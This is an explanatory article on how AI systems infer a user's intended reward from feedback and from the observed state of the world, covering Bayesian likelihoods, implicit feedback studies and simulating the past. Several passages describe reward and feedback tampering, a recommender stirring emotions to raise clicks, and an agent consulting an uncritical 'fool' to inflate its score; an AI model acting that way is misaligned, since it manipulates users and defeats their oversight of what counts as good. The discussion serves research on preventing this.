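# Inferring the intended reward from user feedback and observed states

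## What the agent has to learn, and from what evidence

In reward learning, a machine learning system estimates what a person wants done and then acts on the estimate. Most of the work on it belongs to reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program that chooses actions) tries to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a scoring rule assigns to each situation. Games come with a scoring rule, but tasks like tidying a house, recommending articles or answering questions do not, and a hand-written rule for them tends to leave out something that matters. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how the designer usually starts with a simple rule that seems to fit the user's goals, the agent finds a behaviour that scores highly but that the user did not intend, and the user then has to refine the rule. Many researchers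 now let the system learn the rule from people instead.

The user then provides evidence, but the agent acts in the same world as the user, so its actions can affect that evidence as well as the task.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which divides time into steps. At step t the world is in a state Sₜ, which includes the effects of whatever the user and the agent have already done. The agent takes an action Aₜ, and the world moves to the next state with probability T(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ). A reward function assigns a number Rₜ to each state. A policy, π(Aₜ | Sₜ), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent has to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

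How much a state has to contain depends on the agent's task. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the positions of dirt and obstacles may be enough, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. For an agent that interacts with the wider world, they suggest treating the state as the physical state of the whole universe. That state includes the user's mood, memory and opinions, and in the formalism an action can change these just as it can change the position of a box.

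The paper's running example is much smaller. The agent moves on a board of square cells and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Part of the board is a goal area. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

### The intended and the implemented reward

Using an ordinary MDP means assuming that the designer has chosen the rewards well, so that an agent with a high score has also done the task. The reward tampering paper drops this assumption and works with several reward functions at once. All have the form R(S; Θ) and differ only in the parameters Θ. In the board example, Θ consists of two numbers, the worth of a diamond and the worth of a rock.

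The intended reward, Θ*, is the reward function that describes what the user wants done. The implemented reward, Θₜ, is the one the system computes and optimizes at time t. The same state therefore has two scores:

intended score = R(Sₜ; Θ*)

observed score = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Suppose the user wants diamonds and no rocks, but a programmer has swapped the signs of the two rewards. The agent pushes one rock into an empty goal area. The observed score is +1 and the intended score is −1, but the agent sees only the observed score.

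*UPSHIFT* (2026), a proposal for adapting a language model to individual users, treats the user's subjective satisfaction with a response as the quantity to learn. Neither the model nor an outside algorithm can observe the value of this satisfaction or even its mathematical form, and a better sensor would not help, because the satisfaction exists in the user's judgment. The system can observe the user's behaviour, which is indirect evidence of satisfaction.

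*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar distinction in probabilistic terms. It treats the true reward function as a random variable, because the agent does not know it, and the agent optimizes a proxy that approximates it. The paper also assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. This assumption suits a reward function that somebody writes or fits before the agent starts work, but it is much less suitable when the system keeps re-estimating the reward function from users' behavior, because that behavior depends on the environment and on what the agent has done in it.

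### Feedback and states as evidence

Two kinds of evidence bear on Θ*. One is feedback, D, which is anything the user supplies, deliberately or not, that a system can use to infer the intended reward. Researchers have used demonstrations, advice, spoken instructions and comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Even a designer's handwritten reward function can count. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats such a function as a proxy and poses the problem of inferring the true reward from it, given the decision problem the designer had in mind and a set of possible reward functions.

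Much feedback comes from people who aren't trying to teach the agent. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to answer with YES or NO whether water is wet, the assistant replies with a full sentence, and the user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." The user is only trying to get the right kind of answer, but the complaint is good evidence of what kind of answer they wanted.

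The other kind of evidence is the state itself, because people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. Suppose a household robot enters a study for the first time and finds several hundred books in alphabetical order. Nobody has told the robot how to arrange books, but they don't end up in that order by chance, so someone in the house probably cares about it.

Bayes' rule combines both kinds. In words: the probability of a candidate intended reward, after the evidence is in, is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the candidate were correct. In symbols:

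P(Θ* | S, D) = P(S, D | Θ*) · P(Θ*) / P(S, D)

P(Θ*) is the prior, the left-hand side is the posterior, and P(S, D | Θ*) is the likelihood, the assumed probability of the evidence under each candidate. The denominator only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The likelihood splits into two factors:

P(S, D | Θ*) = P(S | Θ*) · P(D | Θ*, S)

The first factor, P(S | Θ*), accounts for the evidence in the state, and the second, P(D | Θ*, S), accounts for the evidence in the feedback, given that state. If the user's wishes did not affect the state, P(S | Θ*) is the same for every candidate and cancels out. That leaves the prior and P(D | Θ*, S), the two terms Everitt and colleagues use in the 2019 version of the reward tampering paper.

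Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot in the study starts with a probability of 0.25 that the owner cares about the order of the books. The chance of finding the shelves in order is 0.8 if the owner cares and 0.1 if not. Finding them in order gives (0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.2 / 0.275, so the state alone raises the probability to about 0.73. Now the robot puts a book back in the wrong place and the owner moves it. If owners who care do this with probability 0.6, and the others with probability 0.1, the probability rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.0075), or about 0.94.

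All of this depends on the likelihood, P(D | Θ*, S), which the designer has to supply. Θ* never appears in the data, so a system has no examples of intended rewards paired with feedback from which to learn how one produces the other. The likelihood also depends on the state S, because feedback is more likely to concern the current situation than a remote one, and its meaning depends on that situation. The state includes anything the agent has already done to the user. If the robot had announced that a misplaced book would damage the shelf, an owner with no interest in alphabetical order might also have moved the book, and the figures of 0.6 and 0.1 would be wrong.

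Many practical systems skip this step. They use what the 2019 version of the paper calls a naive reward model, a learned reward function that takes all feedback at face value, however the agent obtained it. For example, if the user compares pairs of behaviours, the model's parameters may be chosen to explain as many of the user's choices as possible. The model does not account for what led the user to make those choices.

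### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram helps show where an agent could influence its own evidence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a graph of nodes and arrows, without loops, that has three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's actions. Utility nodes, here called reward nodes, are what the agent maximizes, and no arrows leave them. Chance nodes are everything else. The node shapes are only a convention and vary between papers. The reward tampering paper draws decision nodes as squares, reward nodes as diamonds and chance nodes as circles, while *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) draws reward nodes as octagons.

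An arrow into a chance or reward node stands for causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, often dotted, and shows what the agent can observe before it acts. A policy can use only the information these links provide. No arrow runs from Θ* to any action because the agent never observes the intended reward.

In a content recommender, for example, the decision is which posts to show, the user's opinion is a chance node, and the number of clicks is the reward. Posts influence clicks directly, as when the system shows people what they already like, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinion. *Agent Incentives* points out that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong feelings could raise the click rate.

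An instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to bring about because it leads to more reward. Influencing a chance node can be an instrumental goal only if the agent can affect the node and the node can affect the reward, so the node must lie on a directed path from a decision to a reward. If every path from the node to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, the only reason to influence the node is to make it more informative. For example, wiping a camera lens gives a robot no reward directly, but a clear picture helps it choose its next move.

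Under these rules, a missing path excludes an instrumental goal, but an existing path shows only that the influence is possible, because the variable at the start of an arrow may have no effect on the probabilities of the variable at its end.

The basic diagram for an agent with a naive reward model has the following arrows. The subscripts give the time step.

| Arrow | What it stands for |
|---|---|
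| A₁ → S₂ | The agent's action changes the state of the world |
| Θ* → D₂ | What the user wants affects the feedback |
| S₂ → D₂ | The state, including the user's own condition, also affects the feedback |
| D₂ → R₂ | The reward model turns the feedback into an estimated reward function, which sets the score |
| S₂ → R₂ | The estimated reward function scores the state |
| S₂ and D₂ → A₂ (information links) | The agent sees the state and the feedback before it acts again |

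The agent's first action can affect the score along two paths. Along A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the agent improves the state, for example by bringing in a diamond or writing a better answer. Along A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₂, it changes how the state is judged. Everitt and colleagues call the second path usually undesirable because the user, not the agent, should decide which states are good. It is not always undesirable, since an agent that asks its user an honest question also affects the feedback through the state. The same path therefore covers both honest questions and feedback tampering, which means influencing the feedback so that it no longer reflects the intended reward.

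The agent can take the second route because it learns and optimizes at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues observe that this makes the human's feedback itself a target of optimization, whereas an agent cannot influence feedback that people finished giving before it began to act. Some live systems combine learning and optimizing. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, by serving versions of it to customers, observing how they respond and aggregating the responses into reward signals.

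### The expert and the fool

The 2019 version of the reward tampering paper adapts the rocks and diamonds board into a small test of this problem. Before each episode, the value of a diamond to the user is randomly set to +1 or −1, and the value of a rock is set separately in the same way. This gives four possible users, who want both diamonds and rocks in the goal area, only diamonds, only rocks, or neither. The agent cannot see which user it is working for.

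It can find out by asking. Two feedback signals, D(diamond) and D(rock), normally stand at 0. Elsewhere on the board are an expert and a fool. If the agent visits the expert, the signals take the user's true values. If it visits the fool, who is happy with anything, both signals go to +1, whatever the user wants. The reward model is naive and copies the signals into its estimate without regard to where they came from. The two scores are then:

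intended score = Θ*(diamond) × diamonds in goal area + Θ*(rock) × rocks in goal area

estimated score = D(diamond) × diamonds in goal area + D(rock) × rocks in goal area

The two formulas agree for all four users after a visit to the expert, but after a visit to the fool they agree only for the user who wants both items. The designers want the agent to consult the expert and gather only items worth +1 to the user, but the agent optimizes the estimated score.

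## Turning a user's reactions into evidence

In the test with the expert and the fool, the reward model goes wrong because it copies the fool's signals as if they came from a careful judge. To avoid this, a designer has to describe how users come to react as they do in the likelihood P(D | Θ*, S).

### Users who usually choose the better option

A widely used likelihood for choices is the Boltzmann model, which assumes that the user picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always:

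P(D = c | Θ*, S) = exp(β · R(c; Θ*)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′; Θ*))

Here c is the option the user chose, and the sum runs over every option c′ available to the user in state S. R(c; Θ*) is the reward of what follows from option c if Θ* is the intended reward. β is the user's rationality. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and when β is large the user picks the best option almost every time.

Suppose a user chooses between answers A and B. A is worth 1 more than B under one candidate reward and 1 less under the other, and each candidate has a prior probability of 1/2. If the first candidate is correct, the user chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), where β is the user's rationality. This probability is 0.88 at β = 2 and 0.62 at β = 0.5. If the second candidate is correct, it is 0.12 or 0.38, respectively. Because the priors are equal, when the user chooses A, Bayes' rule raises the belief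 in the first candidate from 0.5 to 0.88 at β = 2 and to 0.62 at β = 0.5. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of the first candidate by exp(β), so four choices at β = 0.5 provide as much evidence as one at β = 2.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) argues for this formula by considering a person who settles for options that are good enough, so that the average reward falls short of the best by some fixed amount. Of the distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution adds the least further information, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. As β goes to infinity, each choice becomes a strict constraint that the intended reward must rank the chosen option at least as high as all the others. This makes the computation easier, but a single mistaken click then permanently rules out the correct candidate.

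The Boltzmann model treats errors as random, with errors that lose more reward being less likely. Someone who politely thanks an assistant after every failure makes the same error each time, so a lower β does not describe their behavior well.

### The options the user did not take

The formula's denominator contains everything the user could have done instead. These alternatives are easy to list when a user compares two behaviours on a screen, but harder when the user pushes a robot's arm aside or turns the robot off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat all three kinds of feedback as reward-rational choices. The designer specifies the options the user chose from and a grounding function, which maps each option to a robot behaviour whose reward the formula can use.

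| Feedback | Options open to the user | Robot behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on display | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the user could have demonstrated | The behaviour itself |
| Correction | Every push the user could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the button or leave it alone | Staying still from now on, or finishing the plan |
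| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the user expected it to do |

The robot can treat a press of the off button as a comparison in which the user preferred stopping now to finishing the plan. The rest of the plan therefore probably has a low reward, and the robot can also use this information later.

The option set also affects what the robot can learn. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a grid with a rug on it. The unknown reward has weights for keeping off the rug, staying clean and reaching a goal. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal is evidence about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration is also evidence that the user wants the robot to reach the goal, because the user could have demonstrated a path that ended somewhere else.

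The size of the set also matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that β = 2 and two candidates are equally likely. Under one, the user values option A at 1 and everything else at 0. Under the other, the user has no preference. If the user picks A over a single alternative, the belief in the first candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.64. With nine alternatives, it rises to 0.82, because a user with no preference would pick A only one time in ten.

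When a user compares options, the designer knows what the options were because the designer presented them. When a user gives a demonstration or presses the off button, the designer has to guess what else the user could have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. For example, if the user is in another room and can't reach the button, not pressing it is the only option. It therefore has probability 1 under every candidate reward and provides no evidence about which one is correct. A robot that assumes the user could have pressed the button will wrongly treat each minute without a press as weak evidence of approval.

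### Users who do not react

The quiet user is a common problem for systems that learn from clicks and copies. People who copy a chatbot's answer probably liked it, but people who don't copy it may have liked it just as much and had no use for a copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate the two parts of this behaviour:

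copy = liked × acted

Each factor is 0 or 1. "Liked" is whether the user likes the answer, and "acted" is whether the user is inclined to give feedback. The user copies the answer only when both are 1. The other three combinations (liked without acting, disliked while ready to act, disliked without acting) look the same in the log.

Users' inclination to act on an answer they like varies with the kind of conversation. Wang and colleagues give the example that people often copy a good answer to a factual question into a document, but rarely copy anything from casual conversation. Suppose users copy only answers they like, with probability 0.4 for factual questions and 0.05 in casual conversation. The prior probability that the user likes an answer is 0.5, and the user does not copy it. For a factual question, the probability falls to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5), or 0.375. In casual conversation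 it falls only to (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5), or 0.487, so not copying is almost no evidence of dislike. A reward model that scored answers by their copy rate would rate factual answers eight times higher than equally popular answers in casual conversation.

The method uses two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates the probability p that the user likes an answer, and the other estimates the probability t that the user acts on an answer they like. For each answer the user didn't copy, the probability that they liked it anyway is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt), the same calculation as in the example. Training uses these probabilities as provisional labels to adjust both networks, then recomputes the labels and repeats. The network that estimates p becomes the reward model.

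To test the method, the researchers took three datasets with explicit ratings of answers and simulated users copying answers by hiding most of the information in the ratings. They compared the method with a naive model that counts every uncopied answer as disliked, using R², the share of the variation in the original ratings that a model accounts for. The method raised R² from 0.12 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.15 to 0.52 on UltraFeedback and from 0.55 to 0.79 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its advantage was greatest when reactions were scarce. On UltraFeedback, the gain in R² was about 0.65 when one in ten liked answers drew a reaction and about 0.10 when nine in ten did.

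The gains are large, but the simulated users followed the same product rule that the method assumes. Real users also copy answers by accident, or copy a bad answer to complain about it elsewhere, and the rule doesn't account for either.

### Reading a reply

A written reply contains more information than a click, but most replies don't comment on the previous answer. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

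They then built a reward model from such messages. The language model assigned each user reply to one of five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral or ambiguous, positive engagement (such as a relevant follow-up question), and explicit satisfaction. It chose neutral when the evidence was weak. The researchers reclassified about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the same user had reacted positively to a closely related message within two turns, and they discarded the rest. This left about 186,000 examples with scores from 1 to 4. The reward model learned to predict the score from the conversation and the answer, without seeing the user's reply.

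The 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers when style is misleading. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On the older RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight. People's ordinary replies can therefore replace much of the paid comparison data, at least for judging answers.

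The interpretation of a few hundred complaints strongly affected how often one reward model favoured refusals. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, even if the refusal is right. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and changed their labels. This raised the share of test cases in which the smaller version of the model preferred a correct refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also made the model favour refusals too often on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right one, and accuracy there fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

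Even a careful reading of replies misses much of what users think. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with language models about their own tasks and privately noted their reactions to the answers. A language model rated how much of each reaction appeared in the user's next message, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage), and the average was 2.00. When three leading models tried to infer the reactions from the conversation and the next message, their guesses scored 2.54 for similarity on a comparable scale. The private notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages. Approval was hidden too. The private reactions were plainly positive 72% of the time, whereas users in Peng's sample hardly ever expressed approval. These gaps are wide, although the participants knew they had to write down their thoughts, which may have sharpened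 their opinions.

Politeness can make a user's reply misleading. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small language models that worked through 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge was a separate, fixed classifier that read the user's reaction. Most of the tasks came from WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the model's exam score was the average match between its purchases and the requests, from 0 to 100. The untrained model scored about 13, and a model trained on attempts that had really succeeded reached about 62.

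Kongsilp built three versions of the classifier. The first learned mainly from Peng's labels. On held-out reactions from the same source, 94% of its verdicts were on the right side, but it classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The second learned from a larger language model, but it could also misclassify thanks as success. When the simulated shoppers reacted with ordinary politeness, three of five runs with this version collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night, and the models mostly stopped buying anything. Each of these three runs had trained on one to three polite farewells from shoppers who had got nothing.

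The third version checks whether the reaction contains a clear verdict on the result, and only then scores it. It classified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of the five runs with it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but only between 9 and 22 by day 60. The lessons from those runs were still mostly correct, but there were only about two a day. Kongsilp did not establish why the scores fell.

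All the shoppers were simulated, and Kongsilp designed both their behaviour and the classifier that interpreted it. The labelling guide for the third version even contains an example almost identical to the farewell that had caused the earlier failures. The result that carries over best to other systems is that the larger language model that supplied the labels classified about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions as approval, although it had written those reactions itself. Using a bigger model is therefore not enough to solve the problem. Interpreting the user's thanks correctly also does not help when the user could not see whether the task had succeeded, as in a second set of experiments.

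### Which action a reaction is about

An agent may have done several things before the user replies, and the likelihood has to connect the reply to the right one. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) does this with hand-written rules. Its assistant keeps notes on a user's preferences and retrieves a few before it answers. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" in the user's next message lower the score of the previous turn, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" raise it. The score counts for less if the new message is on a different subject. Another factor estimates whether the choice of notes was responsible. When a user complains, this factor is 0.9 if the assistant had retrieved no relevant note and 0.2 if it had, because the fault then probably lies in the answer. Without this factor, the numerical profile of the user's preferences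 grew too large and drifted in the wrong direction.

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the timing of a reaction matters by training customer-service agents on conversations with a simulated user. Such training ordinarily gives every step the same credit, based on whether the task succeeded. They added credit for each block of agent actions between two user messages. A block scored +1 if the user then confirmed something, closed the conversation or supplied information the agent had asked for. It scored −1 if the user asked for clarification, challenged a proposal or changed their mind, and 0 if the reply was vague. They compared this score with those of other attempts at the same task and added half of the result to the credit for the final outcome.

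Across nine sets of test tasks, the average success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. Each figure is the average of three training runs. In a single set of control runs with the smaller model, the success rate was 39.4% with correctly timed reactions and 34.7% with no reactions. It was 33.9% with each reaction assigned to the wrong block, one step away, 32.7% with random scores, and 15.1% with reversed scores. The benefit therefore depended on both the content of the reaction and its link to what the agent had just done.

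The gain varied widely across tasks. On one set of telephone-support tasks the larger model rose from 26.3% to 83.6%, while on one set of retail tasks it dropped from 69.0% to 62.3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions are informative when they reveal a consequence of the agent's last actions. In telephone support, the user tries a step on their own device and reports whether it worked. In retail, much of the work happens in a database, and the customer's next message may have little to do with whether the agent did it correctly. A likelihood that interprets "yes, thanks" the same way for every kind of task is therefore a poor design choice.

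The simulated user supplied a hidden label, such as "confirm" or "challenge", with every message, and the training used that label directly. The experiment therefore does not test whether a system can recognise these reactions from text.

### Why the data cannot supply the likelihood

Because Θ* never appears in a log of interactions, a system can estimate only P(D | S) from it, the frequency of each reaction in each situation. This frequency is a weighted average of the likelihood over all candidate rewards:

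P(D | S) = Σ P(D | Θ*, S) · P(Θ* | S)

The log fixes the left-hand side, but many combinations on the right produce the same total. Suppose users copy 20% of a chatbot's answers. They might like half the answers and copy 40% of those, or like a quarter and copy 80% of those. The probability that a user liked an uncopied answer is 0.375 under the first explanation and 0.06 under the second. More records would make the 20% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

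Wang and colleagues model both factors, but the problem remains. They prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the four groups are correct, but the log alone is not enough to confirm that they are. Their equations multiply the liking estimate by the acting estimate to get the probability of a copy, and swapping the two estimates leaves the product unchanged. Telling them apart therefore requires something beyond the fit to the log, such as an assumption about which features of a conversation affect only the inclination to copy.

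The Boltzmann model has the same difficulty. Its probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward, so a careful user with a weak preference can have the same choice probabilities as a careless user with a strong one. The choices also don't determine which option the user prefers. Someone who prefers A and usually picks the option they like better behaves exactly like someone who prefers B and usually picks the option they like less (a negative β). The second explanation is implausible, but it fits the choices equally well, so the designer rules it out by assuming that people tend to choose what they want.

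Existing systems differ in such assumptions. When a user moves on to the next request without comment, Hao and colleagues count this as mildly favourable, while the third version of Kongsilp's classifier does not treat it as evidence either way.

Additional data can make the assumptions easier to defend. Private notes like those Jin and colleagues collected indicate how often people hide dissatisfaction, if the notes are honest and complete. Experimenters can also give people a goal, so that the intended reward is known, and record how they react when an agent succeeds or fails. This measures the likelihood directly for those people and goals. The designer then only has to assume that users with their own goals react the same way.

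A designer who is unsure of a parameter can spread probability over several values. In the example with answers A and B, suppose β is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5. The probability of choosing the better answer is then the average of 0.88 and 0.62, so one choice of A moves the belief that A is better to 0.75. The even split is still the designer's assumption, but it is a weaker one than fixing β at either value.

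## Reading the intended reward from the state of the world

The likelihoods in the previous section all require a user to react to the agent, but the agent can use the factor for the state, P(S | Θ*), before anyone has done so.

The alphabetized books in the study were evidence of this kind, because somebody had arranged them before the robot arrived. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a room with an elaborate house of cards, where even a first-time visitor will move carefully. People can also leave visible evidence of what they have avoided doing. Jeon and colleagues describe a place that people can reach by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet looks untrodden, people have probably been avoiding it on purpose, so a robot should too.

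In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people giving instructions easily forget to mention preferences that the world already satisfies. Someone who sends a robot to the far door doesn't think to add "and don't break the vase" when the vase is intact.

### An intact vase

The simplest case has one object and two candidate rewards. A vase stands in a corridor, and the user has walked past it ten times. A user who cares about the vase breaks it with probability 0.01 on each pass, and an indifferent user breaks it with probability 0.3. (These numbers are invented for illustration, as are the others in this section's vase and household examples.) If the passes are independent, the likelihoods of finding the vase intact are:

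P(intact | cares) = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

P(intact | indifferent) = 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

With a prior of 1/2, the probability that the user cares rises to 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.028), or 0.97.

Each safe pass multiplies the odds that the user cares by 0.99/0.7, or about 1.4. After two passes, the probability that the user cares is only 0.67. The robot therefore has to know roughly how often the user went past and how easily a careless person would have broken the vase. A steel vase would survive with probability 1 under both candidates, so the robot would learn nothing from finding it whole.

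### Summing over possible pasts

In a real room the robot doesn't know how often the user passed the vase, or what else the user did. Shah and colleagues deal with this by considering every possible past. They assume that a person, Alice, acted for T steps before the robot arrived and left the world in the state S₀. The likelihood of that state is:

P(S₀ | Θ*) = Σ P(start) · Π π(Uₜ | Sₜ, Θ*) · P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Uₜ)

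Uₜ is Alice's action at time t. The sum runs over every history that begins T steps ago and ends in S₀, and the product runs over the steps of that history. P(start) is the probability of the history's first state. The factor π is the Boltzmann model, applied at each step to the total reward Alice can still expect. The last factor is the transition probability, written P here because T stands for the number of steps. The formula relies on Θ* influencing the state. Everitt and colleagues exclude this influence in the safety guarantee discussed in a later section.

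Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), looks for the reward that makes S₀ most probable. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the designers list by hand, such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on a carpet. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Choose provisional weights for the features.
2. Calculate how Alice would behave with these weights, starting from the last step and working backwards.
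3. Starting from the state T steps ago, calculate the probability of every state after one step, then after two, and so on up to the present. This gives the probability of S₀ without listing the histories one by one.
4. Change the weights in the direction that makes S₀ more probable, and repeat from step 2.

The direction in step 4 is an average over the histories that end in S₀. Each history pulls the weights towards a reward that would explain Alice's actions in it, and more probable histories count for more. A prior keeps the weights from growing without limit.

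RLSP returns one best set of weights, not a probability for each candidate. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the posterior, but it was slower and noisier in early trials. A robot could use the posterior to find the features it is unsure about and ask Alice about them.

The inferred weights usually don't amount to a task. They explain why Alice ended up in S₀, so they tend to give S₀ the highest score, and a robot that optimized them alone would often stand still. The researchers therefore add them to the reward that Alice has specified for the robot:

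final weights = inferred weights + λ × specified weights

### Results in five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five grid worlds. In four of them, the specified reward sends the robot to a purple door. The first has a vase in the middle of the room. The second has a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The third, the batteries world, also has a train, which stops unless it gets a new battery within ten steps, and one of the two batteries is already gone when the robot arrives. The fourth has a vase on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would have taken. In the fifth world, the specified reward is zero, and there are apple trees and a basket that was empty at the start and now holds two apples.

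The researchers compared RLSP with three other approaches. The first follows only the specified reward. The second adds a penalty for any change in the features. The third, relative reachability, instead adds a penalty for making other states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. The table shows the results when RLSP knows Alice's starting state.

| World | Specified reward alone | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
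|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, reward mentions the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

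In the toy train world, the robot penalized for change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, since the train would have been moving whatever Alice wanted. In the apple world, only RLSP treats the filled basket as evidence of a task and keeps picking apples.

RLSP did not always infer the right reward, even when it produced the right behaviour. In the batteries world, it inferred that Alice wanted a running train and also that she disliked batteries. The two preferences explain a running train and a missing battery about equally well. The mistake did no harm there, but it might in a house where batteries have other uses.

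As with the steel vase, the survival of the far-away vase is no evidence that Alice cared about it, because no sensible route to her goal went near it if she started in the corner where the researchers placed her. When the researchers let RLSP treat every starting state as equally likely, it considered routes on which she would have passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase. This result was lucky, because Alice never took such a route. In the room with the nearby vase, the same uncertainty reduced the inferred penalty for breaking it, because from many of the possible starts she would have had no chance to break it.

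The tests also make it fairly easy to combine the specified and inferred rewards. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) reran them in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, increasing the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they knew that the specified reward led to bad behaviour. A designer who does not know this cannot choose the weight this way.

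### The length of the past

The assumed value of T has a large effect on RLSP's result. Shah and colleagues varied this value while keeping the true T fixed. Performance fell when the assumed T was too small, because one or two actions could have served many different goals.

When the assumed T was too large, RLSP still tended to learn what the robot should not do, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But RLSP became worse at learning tasks. If Alice had 100 steps and picked only two apples, she can't have wanted apples much. In the batteries world, the only history that fits 100 steps has Alice waiting until the 98th to put the battery in, and few rewards would make that behavior likely.

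In these tests, a robot with a wrong T did at worst about as badly as one with only the specified reward. However, Alice did care about the vases and trains, so overconfidence favored the correct conclusion. In the corridor example, a robot that assumes ten passes when there were two will be 97% sure that the user cares, when it should be 67% sure. If the user is indifferent to the object, the robot may take long, unnecessary detours around it.

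### Simulating backwards with learned models

RLSP has to calculate a probability for every state, which is possible on a small board but not for a moving body with continuous positions and speeds. Deep RLSP, by Lindner and colleagues, replaces the exact sum with a sample of possible pasts, which it simulates backwards from the observed state.

This requires two learned models. The inverse policy predicts the user's last action, and the inverse dynamics model predicts the state before that action. Repeating the two predictions T times produces a possible past. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using the behaviour that its current reward estimate would produce, and changes the reward weights by the difference in features between the two paths.

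Suppose the current estimate is that the user wants the vase broken. The backward path ends in the observed room, where the vase is intact, so the vase is intact along the whole path. On the forward path, the simulated user breaks it. This difference lowers the estimated reward for a broken vase, and the correction stops when the two paths match.

Another network learns the features by encoding each recorded state as a list of 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the state. The reward is still a weighted sum of these features, because a single state contains too little information to determine an unrestricted reward function. An unrestricted function could give 1 to the observed state and 0 to all others.

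With the hand-made features, Deep RLSP succeeded in the same small worlds as RLSP. Lindner and colleagues then tested it in the MuJoCo physics simulator, on tasks that included balancing a pole and controlling a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah". They trained a policy on the true reward, took a few states from its behaviour, and gave Deep RLSP only those states. They also tested a much simpler method, which ignores the past and rewards the agent for keeping its features similar to the average of the observed states. The table shows the true reward each method earned when given ten states, averaged over three runs.

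| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Matching the observed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 |
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |

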